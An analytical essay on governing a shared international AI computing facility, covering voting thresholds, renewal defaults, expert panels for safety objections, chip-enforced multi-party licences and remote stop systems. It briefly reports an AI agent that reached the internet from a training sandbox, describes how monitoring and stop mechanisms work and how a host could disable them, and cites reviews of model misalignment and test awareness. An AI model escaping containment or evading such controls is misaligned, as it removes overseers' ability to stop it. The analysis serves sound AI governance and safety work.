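The Security Council was still divided over Iran in June 2026, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. Its sanctions committee could not work regularly, and the United States complained that two members were blocking the committee's report. The panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions never had any members because the candidates did not get the required approval, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Restoring the sanctions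 took no further vote, but opponents could still obstruct the decisions needed to enforce them.

The host could do something similar in a computing facility. If the partners failed to renew A's run, A might deny that the approval had expired or hold up the appointment of anyone sent to check. The treaty should therefore order the operator to halt the run when the period ends, without another vote, and give the other partners' inspectors a standing right to enter. (Chip licences that expire could do part of this automatically.)

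Snapback also shows that a default can give a single state bargaining power. The Europeans could start the 30-day clock and then set conditions for stopping it. They asked for inspections and talks, but if any partner could start a similar clock against a harmless run, D could ask for machine time in return for stopping it.

### Defaults for routine, large and novel work

Nobody has written comparable default rules for a shared AI facility, so the rules below are a possible design. They assume one vote per partner.

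| Workload | To start | To continue |
|---|---|---|
| Routine: small and of a familiar type | starts unless three partners block it within two days | runs until finished |
| Large: above the size limit, familiar methods | does not start unless four partners approve | stops after 14 days unless three partners renew it |
| Novel: new methods or uses, at any size | does not start unless four partners approve, with a small trial first | stops after 7 days unless three partners renew it |

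A "starts unless blocked" rule suits routine work because staff would screen the jobs first and a mistake would usually do little damage. UN Security Council Resolution 2231 had a similar rule for sales of nuclear equipment to Iran. A commission of the nuclear deal's members reviewed each proposed sale, and its recommendation took effect unless the Council rejected it within five working days.

The same default would be dangerous for large runs. Suppose it took four votes to block one. B, C and D could all object to the host's dangerous run, and it would still start if E abstained. If a run instead needs four votes to start, an abstention counts against it.

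Novel work needs its own category because size is a poor guide to the danger of an unfamiliar method. A small experiment in which AI systems redesign their own training could deserve more attention than a large run that repeats last year's method. The applicant would prefer to call its job routine. The test ban treaty has a useful rule for such disputes. When members disagree about whether a question is one of substance, they treat it as one unless two-thirds decide otherwise. The partners could similarly treat a disputed workload as novel unless four of the five agreed that it was not. D could then force a vote on the label but could not win it alone.

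### Seven votes on one run

Timed renewal lets the partners stop a run without winning a vote against its supporters. If they approve a 90-day run for 14 days at a time, it needs seven approvals, six for the first 84 days and one for the last six. Under unanimity, every partner gets seven chances to block the run or to demand payment for letting it go on.

Even honest partners would stop many safe runs this way. The table uses the same figures as the earlier comparison of thresholds, in which each partner approves a safe run with probability 0.9. It also assumes that the partners judge the run afresh at every vote.

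| Votes needed to start | Votes needed to renew | Safe 90-day runs that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 4 | 55% |
| 4 | 3 | 87% |
| 4 | no renewal | 92% |

The 2.5 per cent is 0.9 to the power of 35, with one factor for each partner at each vote. Real partners would mostly repeat their earlier answer unless something had changed, so fewer safe runs would fail. But a partner that is holding out can block a run without having changed its mind.

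A holdout's bargaining position also improves as the run goes on. At the earlier price of $20 billion for five years, 90 days of machine time is worth about $986 million. Suppose the applicant expects the finished model to be worth $1.5 billion. Before the run starts, the applicant expects to gain $514 million from it, so it would pay at most that much for D's vote. By day 84, it has used $920 million of machine time and needs only $66 million more to finish the model, so it would pay up to about $1.43 billion for the vote.

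That sum assumes an unfinished model is worth nothing. In practice, developers save copies during training, and a copy from day 84 might be nearly as good as the final version. This reduces what D can demand, but it also makes a late stop less useful for safety, because the saved copies of a dangerous model may already pose most of the danger. When an approval expires, the operator should therefore lock the saved copies as well as halt the run.

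### An easier vote for renewal

Requiring four votes to start a run and three to renew it removes most of the holdout problem, because no single partner can prevent a renewal. It also keeps much of the protection. Suppose A, B, C and D approve a run, and C and D later change their minds. Only A and B still support it, so it ends at the next renewal. If the run continued by default unless four partners voted against it, C, D and E would be one vote short of stopping it.

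The difference is large when the host always votes to continue. Suppose a run has become dangerous, and each of the other four partners independently recognises this with probability 0.8. If renewing the run takes three votes, the host needs at least two of the others to miss the danger, and the run continues after the next vote 18 per cent of the time. If stopping the run takes four votes, all four must recognise the danger, and the run continues 59 per cent of the time.

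In the lone warning case, though, D still loses every renewal vote four to one. In the emergency stop case, A cannot renew the run alone, but the partners might have to wait up to 14 days for the approval to expire, which is far too long if a model is attacking other computers.

Shorter periods would reduce the wait but require more votes. It would be better to combine the operator's standing authority to pause a run with the test ban treaty's rule for inspectors who recommend ending their own work. If the facility's safety staff paused a run, it would stay stopped unless four partners voted to resume it. Partner A would therefore need three allies to overrule the staff. This rule works only if A has no power to appoint or dismiss the staff.

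### Deadlines

A deadline stops a partner from delaying a decision indefinitely by asking for more information, but the rules also need a default for when a partner has not responded by then. Treating silence as approval gives an applicant reason to submit a long and confusing safety case just before a holiday, while treating it as refusal lets a partner block a run by not responding.

For a large run, silence should count as refusal, but the partners should have enough time to review the request. A month might be reasonable for a first approval, and four days for a renewal if the applicant has reported throughout. This period should start only when the staff confirm that the file is complete. The director-general of the OPCW makes a similar check of inspection requests before preparations begin. The chair should have to put the question to a vote before the deadline, as the Council's president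 did under Resolution 2231.

How much harm an absent partner can do depends on the threshold. Under unanimity, one absence would end a run at its next renewal, but if renewal took three votes, the other four partners could still renew without D. Lowering the threshold after the deadline, as Intelsat did after 60 days, would only encourage the applicant to wait.

### Work that continues during a deadlock

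Some work should continue even when the partners disagree. United Nations Resolution 2231 lists work of this kind. It allowed other states, even after sanctions returned, to help Iran rebuild its Arak reactor to an agreed design, convert machines at its Fordow plant to produce stable isotopes, and exchange enriched uranium for natural uranium. All three activities were meant to make Iran's nuclear programme less useful for weapons, so stopping them to punish Iran would have been self-defeating.

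For a computing facility, the list might include cooling, physical security, cyber-defence, backups, guarding the saved copies of a halted model, and running safety tests on it. The tests matter most because they could produce evidence that settles the disagreement. They would need limits, because an applicant could otherwise keep training the model and call it a test.

Routine jobs that staff have already cleared could also continue, so D would gain less from a bluff. The list should exclude every workload that needs a vote, and adding to it should take four votes. Otherwise A could call its own run essential to national security, much as the EU can when it wants direct access to EuroHPC's machines.

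The budget needs a separate rule, because a partner that cannot block a run might block the funding for electricity instead. ITER's draft financial rules let staff keep spending part of the previous year's budget when the new one was late. A similar rule here should cover essential and routine work but exclude new large runs. A budget dispute then could not shut down the safety systems, and A could not use the previous year's budget to start a run that the partners had never approved.

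## Can a veto be confined to dangerous runs?

No one can tell from a vote count whether D's warning is true or invented, so someone has to examine the reasons behind it. With a safety-only objection, any partner could hold up a run by naming a specific danger, and an independent panel would decide whether the hold should last.

### The objection, step by step

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), the closest published proposal, would let universities and other research institutions veto harmful uses of their work, but only in cases that meet conditions set in advance. Groups would make the decisions, with appeals and protection against retaliation. A shared facility could copy that structure, but one of the conditions, credible military use, would not suit it. Almost any frontier model has military uses, so a partner could object to nearly every run by a rival.

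A list for the facility might instead cover help with making biological or chemical weapons, serious cyberattacks, models that act outside their operators' control, and theft of the model. It would not cover a rival's economic or military gain, so a partner that fears such a gain would have to seek protection in the standing rules, such as a ban on training for military purposes.

The rest of the procedure could look like this, with illustrative numbers.

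| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| Who may object? | any partner, including one that is not paying for the run |
| What must it submit? | a listed danger, how the run would cause it, the evidence, and a test that could prove the claim wrong |
| When? | in the first week after the applicant's file is complete; later only with new evidence |
| How long does the hold last? | 21 days, plus 14 more if the panel needs to run a test |
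| Who reviews it? | five experts, none of them nominated by the applicant or the objector |
| What if the panel rejects the objection? | the ordinary vote decides |
| What if the panel upholds it? | the run stays on hold until the panel clears a revised version or all five partners vote to go ahead |

Each partner would nominate two experts, and four of the five partners would have to accept each one. In a dispute between A and D, the facility would draw the panel by lot from the six experts whom B, C and E had nominated. CERN's managers, by contrast, picked the first reviewers of their own collider.

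The early deadline is meant to discourage bluffing. If the partners have a month to study a large run, a panel that starts in the first week can usually report before they vote, so an unfounded objection does not delay the applicant. A late objection could interrupt a run that has already started. The panel should therefore have two days, before the 21 days begin, to decide whether the evidence is new.

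The panel should also finish its review if D withdraws the objection. Otherwise D could file an objection and then withdraw it in exchange for machine time from A.

Overriding the panel has to take more votes than the original approval. In the lone warning case, A, B, C and E have four votes. If four votes could also override the panel, the same partners could approve the run again, and the panel's finding would have no effect unless it changed someone's mind. Requiring all five votes gives D a veto, but only over runs that independent experts have found dangerous. D could still sell its vote on such a run, though it would then be accepting a danger it had pointed out itself.

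### What the panel changes for D

Suppose the panel upholds 80 per cent of true warnings and 10 per cent of invented ones. The table compares it with a panel that does no better than chance. In both requests, the other four partners want the run.

| Rule | Lone warning: dangerous run goes ahead | Bargaining objection: harmless run blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Four of five votes, no objection procedure | 100% | 0% |
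| Objection with a good panel | 20% | 10% |
| Objection with a coin-toss panel | 50% | 50% |
| D has a veto | 0% | 100% |

In the bargaining case, D might claim that A's model could help someone design a virus. D would have to explain why and propose a test. If the panel ran the test on a small version of the model and found nothing, the run would go ahead with its four votes. In the lone warning case, D would submit its scientists' evidence, and the other partners would learn about it. B, C or E might then vote against the run, which would block it without the panel.

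D could still ask for money not to file an objection. In the earlier example, the applicant would have paid up to $514 million for D's vote on a harmless run. If there is only a one in ten chance that the panel wrongly blocks the run, avoiding the objection is still worth about $51 million to the applicant, which gives D a strong reason to threaten a false one. A partner whose objection the panel finds frivolous could therefore need a second partner's support to object for the next year. A partner that objects honestly but turns out to be wrong should lose nothing, because its next warning might be correct.

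The procedure fails if D cannot show the panel its evidence, or if nobody knows how to test for the danger. It also fails if D is bluffing about a danger that the panel cannot rule out, because D can point to what the experts do not know without faking any evidence.

### Should the applicant lose its vote?

Under a four-of-five rule, A already needs three of the other four to approve its run, so barring A from voting and still requiring those three would change nothing. Requiring all four would cut the share of dangerous runs that pass from 2.7 to 0.16 per cent, but it would also cut the share of safe runs that pass from 94.8 to 65.6 per cent and give each of the four a veto it could sell.

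A ban on applicants voting on their own runs is also easy to avoid. A could ask another partner to submit the run and then vote for it. The partners could treat anyone who will receive the finished model as an applicant, but in a joint project that might be everybody. A could also complain that its rival B may still vote, even though B has as much interest in blocking the run as A has in starting it.

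If each partner has one vote, A can vote on its own run as long as it cannot veto it. The case for barring A from that vote is stronger under weighted voting, because A's 40 per cent provides most of the votes its run needs. Under either system, A should have no part in choosing the panel for its own case.

### Why stopping should take fewer votes

Suppose a run needs four votes to begin, and A, B, C and D approve it while E opposes it. D then changes its mind after an interim test. Only three partners now support the run, which would not have been enough to start it. By that reasoning, two opponents should be able to stop such a run.

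The table shows the effect of different thresholds. The assumptions are the same as for renewal votes, except that each partner other than A is also assumed to see a danger in a safe run with probability 0.1.

| Votes needed to stop | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 5.2% |
| 3 | 82% | 0.37% |
| 4 | 41% | 0.01% |

If 1 per cent of runs are dangerous, lowering the threshold for stopping a run from four votes to three stops 41 more dangerous runs and about 36 more safe ones in every 10,000 runs. That is worth doing even if a missed danger is no more harmful than a mistaken stop. Lowering the threshold from three votes to two stops another 15 dangerous runs and about 481 more safe ones, so a missed danger would have to be about 31 times as harmful as a mistaken stop to justify the change.

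A mistaken stop can be cheap because the operator can usually resume the run from a saved copy. At the earlier price of $20 billion for five years, three idle days cost about $33 million. Letting any two partners order a three-day pause is therefore worthwhile if a missed danger would do more than about $1 billion of damage. A longer stop could require three votes, which matches the rule that a run ends when three partners refuse to renew it. Two partners could still threaten a pause to get machine time, but the applicant would lose little unless the partners could repeat the pause without new evidence.

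This works only if A cannot veto a stop order by claiming a host's say over safety. ITER's rules might allow such a veto.

### A technical body under two vetoes

Scher and colleagues divide the work between experts and governments in their November 2025 draft agreement. A technical body led by a Director-General would make most decisions. An Executive Council would sit above it, with the United States and China as its first members. The Council would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions.

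A state that wanted to carry out a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to give the technical body all its training code, supervised access to its data and an estimate of the run's size. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, but the draft does not limit refusals to that ground or require inspectors to give reasons. Either country could therefore block a third state's harmless run and ask for an unrelated favour in return for approving it.

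Since a veto protects whatever happens by default, its effect on safety depends on the decision.

| Decision | If one Council member objects |
|---|---|
| Approve a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | the run does not start |
| Raise the limit on training | the lower limit stays |
| Lower the limit in an emergency | the higher limit returns after 30 days |
| Pause a run that looks dangerous | the run can continue |

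The problem is in the last two rows. The Director-General could lower the limit at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change would last only 30 days unless the Council approved it. Suppose a new training method made small models much more capable, and the Director-General cut the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. If the United States refused to approve the change, an American company planning a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP could wait 30 days and then start. The article on the Council does not settle whether the Director-General could make the same change again, or whether a member could veto it before the 30 days were over.

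Pause orders have a similar weakness. The technical body could pause a run that showed worrying abilities until it judged the run safe to continue. But the draft gives each Council member a veto over the body's decisions and makes no exception for pauses or for a member's own runs. Read literally, the draft would let the United States cancel a pause on an American run.

Adding members to the Council would make an emergency limit even harder to keep. If each member independently recognised the need for it with probability 0.8, two members would both approve it 64 per cent of the time, while all five members of a larger Council would do so 33 per cent of the time.

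The drafters accept these vetoes because they think no agreement can work without both powers. They could keep the vetoes and change the default, so that an emergency limit stayed in force until the Council agreed to lift it. Either power could then veto lifting the limit. But a country behind in AI could keep a mistaken limit in place to hold back the leader. A review by an independent panel after 30 days would reduce that risk.

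Under a related treaty draft, an international agency would decide by itself on runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. National inspectors would have no role in approving runs, which removes one way for a state to sell its consent. A run could start if the agency did not reply within 30 days, but the agency could extend that period as often as it liked. States could appeal against excessive delays.

The agency would not tell other states about a declared run unless it found a violation. That would protect trade secrets, but D could not raise a safety objection to a run it did not know about. Scher and colleagues propose that the technical body share information about declared runs with the United States and China, which would help those two but not a smaller state.

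### Can experts judge the danger?

Scher and colleagues think nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before it is trained, but the panel would have to make that prediction in its most important cases.

It is hard to judge whether a model is dangerous even after it is finished, when more evidence is available. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it called the report's evidence inadequate and relied instead on its own later tests and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field since its release. A panel judging a run before training would have neither kind of evidence.

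A second METR review looked at misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk from Anthropic's models in July was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal report, so reviewers with more access might have been surer. But the partners would build their facility to train more capable models, and each one would weaken the main reason for thinking the risk is low.

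More access did not remove the uncertainty in November. METR saw extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and again found the risk low, but thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A panel will therefore often conclude that a run is probably safe but that it cannot be certain. What it should do then depends on the standard of proof. Let p be the probability that the run is dangerous and R, as before, the harm of a wrong approval divided by that of a wrong refusal. Blocking the run does less expected harm when

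p > 1 / (1 + R)

If R is 200, the panel should block any run it thinks has more than about a 0.5 per cent chance of being dangerous. Experts who lack good methods will rarely be able to put the chance below that, so D could block almost any run by pointing to their uncertainty. If the panel instead had to find danger more likely than not, it would reject nearly every warning, including correct ones.

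A better question for the panel is whether the safety case answers the specific danger D has named. Experts are better at finding gaps in an argument than at quantifying the risk of a catastrophe. In its May review, for example, METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and overlooked the risk from AI that speeds up research without fully automating it. The French nuclear regulator's refusal at ITER also rested on faults that engineers could check and repair. D could not win such a review just by saying the future is uncertain, and A would know what it had to fix.

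The panel should also be able to run its own tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should produce new evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims are still too vague to verify. She notes that nobody has a settled way to measure that risk, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests that companies report.

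Small trial runs would help, since the panel could examine a real model before the partners committed to a large one. But trials can also mislead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that abilities may change suddenly as models get larger, and that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. The partners would have good reason to stop if a trial found a danger, but finding nothing is weaker evidence, so they should repeat the tests as the full run grows.

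### Secret evidence and loyal experts

If D learned of the danger from a spy, it may be unwilling to show the panel how it knows. Company secrets are easier to handle because reviewers can read them in private. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw confidential evidence and published their main conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, but they could say which findings depended on the redacted evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible readings, so outsiders had to trust the reviewers' interpretation as well as their honesty.

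D may be able to protect its source by asking for a test. If a spy in A's laboratory reports that the training data include instructions for making a virus more infectious, D can ask the panel to search the data for them. The panel does not need to know why D asked. The search requires access to the data, and Scher and colleagues would give the technical body's staff that access at the site, under supervision. The method will not work for a warning about intentions, such as a plan by A's army to copy the finished model. In that case, the panel could at most ask for stronger protection of the copies.

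Experts may also follow their governments. Suppose each of five panel members recognises a real danger with probability 0.8, and three must agree to uphold a warning. If all five are independent, they uphold 94 per cent of true warnings. If one member always votes against upholding, as A wishes, the panel upholds 82 per cent, and if two do, it upholds 51 per cent. Excluding A's own nominees is not enough, because A can put pressure on B's nominees or offer them jobs.

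Long, non-renewable terms would make the experts less dependent on the governments that nominated them. Keeping individual votes secret would make it harder to punish or reward experts for how they voted. The panel should still publish its reasons, and as much of its evidence as it can. Cotra argues that publishing lets other scientists judge the evaluators, and makes it harder for companies to get away with choosing friendly ones. It would also help B, C and E notice if the panel had ignored a good warning in order to please A. This safeguard becomes weaker as more of the evidence is kept secret.

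A powerful state may refuse to let any panel overrule it, however independent the experts are. D is better off with the panel than with a four-of-five vote, which it would lose. A also has some reason to accept the panel if the alternative is unanimity, which would let D block a run without evidence. But if A can train the model in its own data centre, it may accept neither rule.

If A and B will join only with a veto over the panel, the partners could let them veto a decision to clear a run but not a decision to hold one. Their governments could then overrule the experts only to be more cautious. This would give them less power than the draft superintelligence agreement offers the United States and China, and A might turn it down.

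## Can the hardware enforce the vote?

B, C, D and E can vote to stop A's run, but the machines are on A's territory, and A's police, engineers and power company could keep them running. The vote binds A only if the others can stop the machines without its help. Several researchers propose building this ability into the chips, so that a large run works only while enough partners approve it. No working version exists yet, and a government that held the building would have time to attack the chips.

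### Signing a job

A digital signature lets a machine check who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since. Each partner would keep a secret number, its private key, and publish a matching public key. To approve a run, the partner would use its private key to sign a file containing the run's code, its limit in FLOP and an expiry date. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can make one. If A later raised the FLOP limit, the signatures would no longer match the file.

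Under k-of-n approval, a chip starts a job only if it has valid signatures from at least k of the n partners, such as four of five. Weighted votes would work too, with A's signature counting for 40 points and E's for 8. The partners could use the same method to approve changes to the chips' rules.

The choice of k also matters because keys can be lost or stolen and signing computers can fail. Suppose an approval lasts one hour and each partner's computer renews it automatically unless the partner objects. A 90-day run then needs 2,160 renewals. The last column of the table assumes that each partner's computer is down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others.

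| Signatures needed | Other partners' keys A would have to steal | Keys the partners can lose before the chips lock | Accidental interruptions in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 0 | 106 |

Unanimity would interrupt the run more than once a day even if nobody objected to it.

### Chips that check the rules

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed design. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor, which handles everything that enters or leaves the chip. The guarantee processor could count operations, check signatures and block a job that breaks the rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that wipes the secret keys inside. The owners could also choose to have this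 mechanism permanently disable the chip.

In the companion report on international uses, Aarne and Petrie describe a simple way for states to control the rules. A group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would hold the keys.

- New rules take effect only if every approver signs them.
- Each set of rules expires after a fixed time, such as three months, and the chips lock if nobody has installed a valid replacement.
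- A smaller group, such as a majority of the approvers, can extend the old rules.

The power to extend an existing rule keeps a single approver from stopping the whole system by blocking a new one. In the model facility, D could block a new rule, but any three partners could extend the old one. As with renewing a run, which also takes three votes, keeping a rule is easier than changing it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that the expiry date also depends on a reliable clock inside the enclosure.

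The partners would have to trust the chips as well as the rules. If one of A's companies made the guarantee processors, B might suspect a backdoor. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each make a processor, and the chip would lock if the two gave different results. They think it would be tolerable for security to rise from 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of the machines. On $20 billion of machines, that would add about $1 billion.

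Inspectors could also take a random sample of finished devices and test them thoroughly. If they test a share p of the devices and n have been tampered with, the probability that the sample includes at least one of these is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Testing one device in a thousand would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered devices, assuming the tests reveal the alteration. The chance is above 99.9 per cent for 10,000 altered devices, but only 0.1 per cent for a single one. Sampling therefore protects much better against a secret training run, which needs many altered chips, than against the theft of a finished model, which may need only one.

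### Who sets the level of safety?

Suppose the chips start with a limit of 10^27 FLOP per run. B, C, D and E want to lower it to 10^25, but A won't accept anything below 10^26. Since everyone has to sign, the limit can't fall below 10^26. Aarne and Petrie conclude that the most risk-tolerant approver largely determines how much risk the system allows, and that a larger group will generally include a more risk-tolerant approver.

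That conclusion depends on the starting rules. If the chips started with a limit of 10^24 FLOP, every partner would have to sign any increase, so the most cautious partner would decide how far the limit rose. Aarne and Petrie see good reasons to start with fairly permissive rules and add restrictions as evidence of danger appears. But A could then veto each restriction, so partners who expect to disagree about the evidence would be safer starting with a low limit.

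They could instead let four of the five change the rules. A could then no longer veto a lower limit, but the other four could also write a rule that slowed only the kind of model A uses, or press A to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto for this reason. States might accept a supermajority if they were unsure who would be outvoted, but a partner that already leads in AI has little doubt that it would be the target.

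The number of approvers matters for extensions too. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver. If C, D and E shared a key, there would be three approvers, and an extension would need two signatures. A and B could then refuse to extend the rules until the smaller states gave in to a demand. With five separate keys, it would take three partners to block an extension. The lockout would also affect the partners that caused it, so the threat is most believable from those with other data centres at home.

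A majority could also sign stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own use. This would be harder to hide in one shared building than in data centres around the world. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a sealed device that cannot sign two conflicting sets of rules, though they leave the details to further research.

### What still runs during a lockout

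A lockout would do less damage if the chips could fall back on a set of permanently allowed uses, which Petrie and colleagues call a baseline ruleset and compare to a bill of rights. This ruleset could allow any computation on a group of chips too small to be dangerous. It could also allow jobs that the authorities had signed as safe, such as running a known model with its safeguards in place or a common scientific simulation.

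With such a baseline, D could no longer threaten to shut down everyone's routine work by withholding its signature. It could still hold up large training runs, which the baseline would exclude. Aarne and Petrie think the baseline might make a separate power of extension unnecessary, but they doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

The partners cannot reliably withdraw a permanent permission. If they approve a model and later discover that it helps people make weapons, the chips may go on running it. Petrie and colleagues also consider the baseline technically very challenging, because owners may not install corrections, so the first version would have to be nearly free of mistakes.

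Aarne and Petrie also consider letting any approver halt AI development by refusing to renew the rules. They argue that some people could see this as desirable, because advanced AI might threaten everyone's survival and so should perhaps go ahead only if all the major parties consent. They think this would be most feasible if separate chips, under baseline rules, kept existing AI services running while research stopped.

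The argument is strongest if the rules cover nearly all the world's advanced chips, since A could otherwise continue at home. It also assumes that approvers would veto because they fear the technology, not to catch up with a rival or get paid.

### A kill switch for every founder

Forethought would give every founder kill switches to protect the other founders if the United States, which would host half the computing power, took full control after creating AGI. If each leader could use a switch alone, New Zealand could stop a run that the other eight had approved, regardless of the treaty's majority rules.

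In the model facility, such switches would let B, C, D or E stop A's dangerous run at once without a vote, and D could act on its lone warning. But D could also threaten to stop a harmless run on day 84 of 90, when the applicant in the earlier example would pay up to $1.43 billion to finish. A switch gives a holdout more leverage than a vote at a scheduled meeting because the holdout can choose the moment when a stop would cost the applicant most.

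Under Forethought's other safeguard, the project would, if technically feasible, encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders. Decrypting them would require agreement from two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Each founder would have one vote, so the United States' majority of the equity would give it no extra say, and any four founders could keep a finished model locked. This protects stored copies better than a training run in progress, because training requires usable weights.

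Letting any two of the five partners pause a run would be a reasonable compromise, and it fits the earlier suggestion of a three-day pause. The chips could require signatures from four partners every hour, so two partners could pause a run by withholding theirs. After three days, three signatures could be enough to restart it.

### How fast can a stop be?

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a system that stops jobs on the company's own research machines. It reported that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps. Monitoring models examine the reasoning and actions of the model in training, and can raise an alert or pause the job themselves. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output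 from the model, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from a cache, a temporary store of permissions, and OpenAI wants to remove it. If Control Room fails, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until the system is working again.

Two months earlier, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reported that an agent had reached the internet from a training sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. The 2.5 hours are not directly comparable to the 35 seconds, which begin only after a person or the monitoring system has decided to act. The system works by blocking a model's output, which stops training in which the model learns from its own attempts at a task. A run in which the model learns only from existing text might need a different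 switch.

In a shared facility, a shutdown that fast would help only if the operator or the monitoring software could act before the partners voted. The partners would also find it harder to agree on monitoring, because A might not want B's staff to read the reasoning of a model A was training for its own use.

OpenAI owns its machines, writes the software that controls them and wants the stop command to work. The operator of a shared facility could use a similar system to stop a run in an accident if A also wanted it stopped. But if A wanted the run to continue, it could order engineers to replace the software that checks permissions, or cut the connection that carries the stop command.

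Petrie and colleagues regard an expiring licence as the only reliable way to shut down a chip remotely. The chip's owner controls what information reaches it and can block an order to stop, but blocking messages cannot keep the chip running if it needs a new signature to continue.

### If the host seizes the site

Suppose A's soldiers occupy the building, send the other partners' staff home and cut the outside connections. With ordinary chips, A would then control the whole facility, and the others could respond only with sanctions, a refusal to supply parts, or force.

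If the chips needed signatures, A could keep working only until the current approval expired. If that approval lasted three months and A acted just after a renewal, it could finish a 90-day run. A 14-day or hourly approval would be too short for that. A could try to open the enclosures, but if the protection worked, A would lose the keys inside and perhaps the chips.

The protection might not work, because A would have the devices, skilled engineers and plenty of time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the security features in today's commercial chips fall well short of what would resist a state with physical access, though the gap is narrowing. It recommends aiming for devices that reliably show signs of tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, rather than devices that nobody can break into. Such devices would reveal a secret attack to the other partners but would not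 stop an open one.

Even imperfect chips could make a seizure less attractive. Aarne and Petrie model a race between two blocs and find that an agreement can hold if three conditions are roughly met. Each side values victory at no more than about 1.5 times the present balance of power, breaking the agreement first gives at most a 75 per cent chance of winning, and an uncontrolled race carries at least a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. Counting the present balance as 1, and both defeat and catastrophe as 0, breaking the agreement is worth

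0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.01

This is almost the same as staying in. If the seized chips kept working and raised A's chance of winning to 90 per cent, a seizure would be worth about 1.2. If they locked and A's chance fell to 60 per cent, it would be worth 0.81. These inputs are guesses, and a government that saw no risk of catastrophe would find a seizure more tempting.

Dividing the machines among several countries would also reduce what A could gain, and needs no new technology. If A housed only half of them, the other countries would keep the rest. But A might still make or buy chips without the built-in rules. Aarne and Petrie accept that states able to manufacture their own chips could leave such an agreement gradually, though the other members would have some time to react.

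### How close the technology is

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms. The ratings differ widely among the mechanisms that matter most for enforcing a vote.

| Mechanism | State in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors at the site | usable now |
| Expiring licences that use existing chip security | near-term |
| Expiring licences that resist a hostile state | needs research and development |
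| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | needs research and development |
| Off-switches built into the chip | needs research and development |
| Training runs that several parties must sign | speculative, with no prototype |

Signing a file with several keys is fairly simple, but nobody has demonstrated a large training run that its host cannot continue without those signatures. The designers would also have to decide who holds the keys, what happens when a signatory does not respond, and how much delay the checks may add.

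According to an estimate cited in the same work, on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have them. A shared facility could skip much of the second period because it would need the controls only on its own chips. The partners would still have to rely on locks, seals, cameras and resident inspectors for several years. With these, B could learn within minutes that A had ignored a vote, but B would have to find its own way to make A comply.
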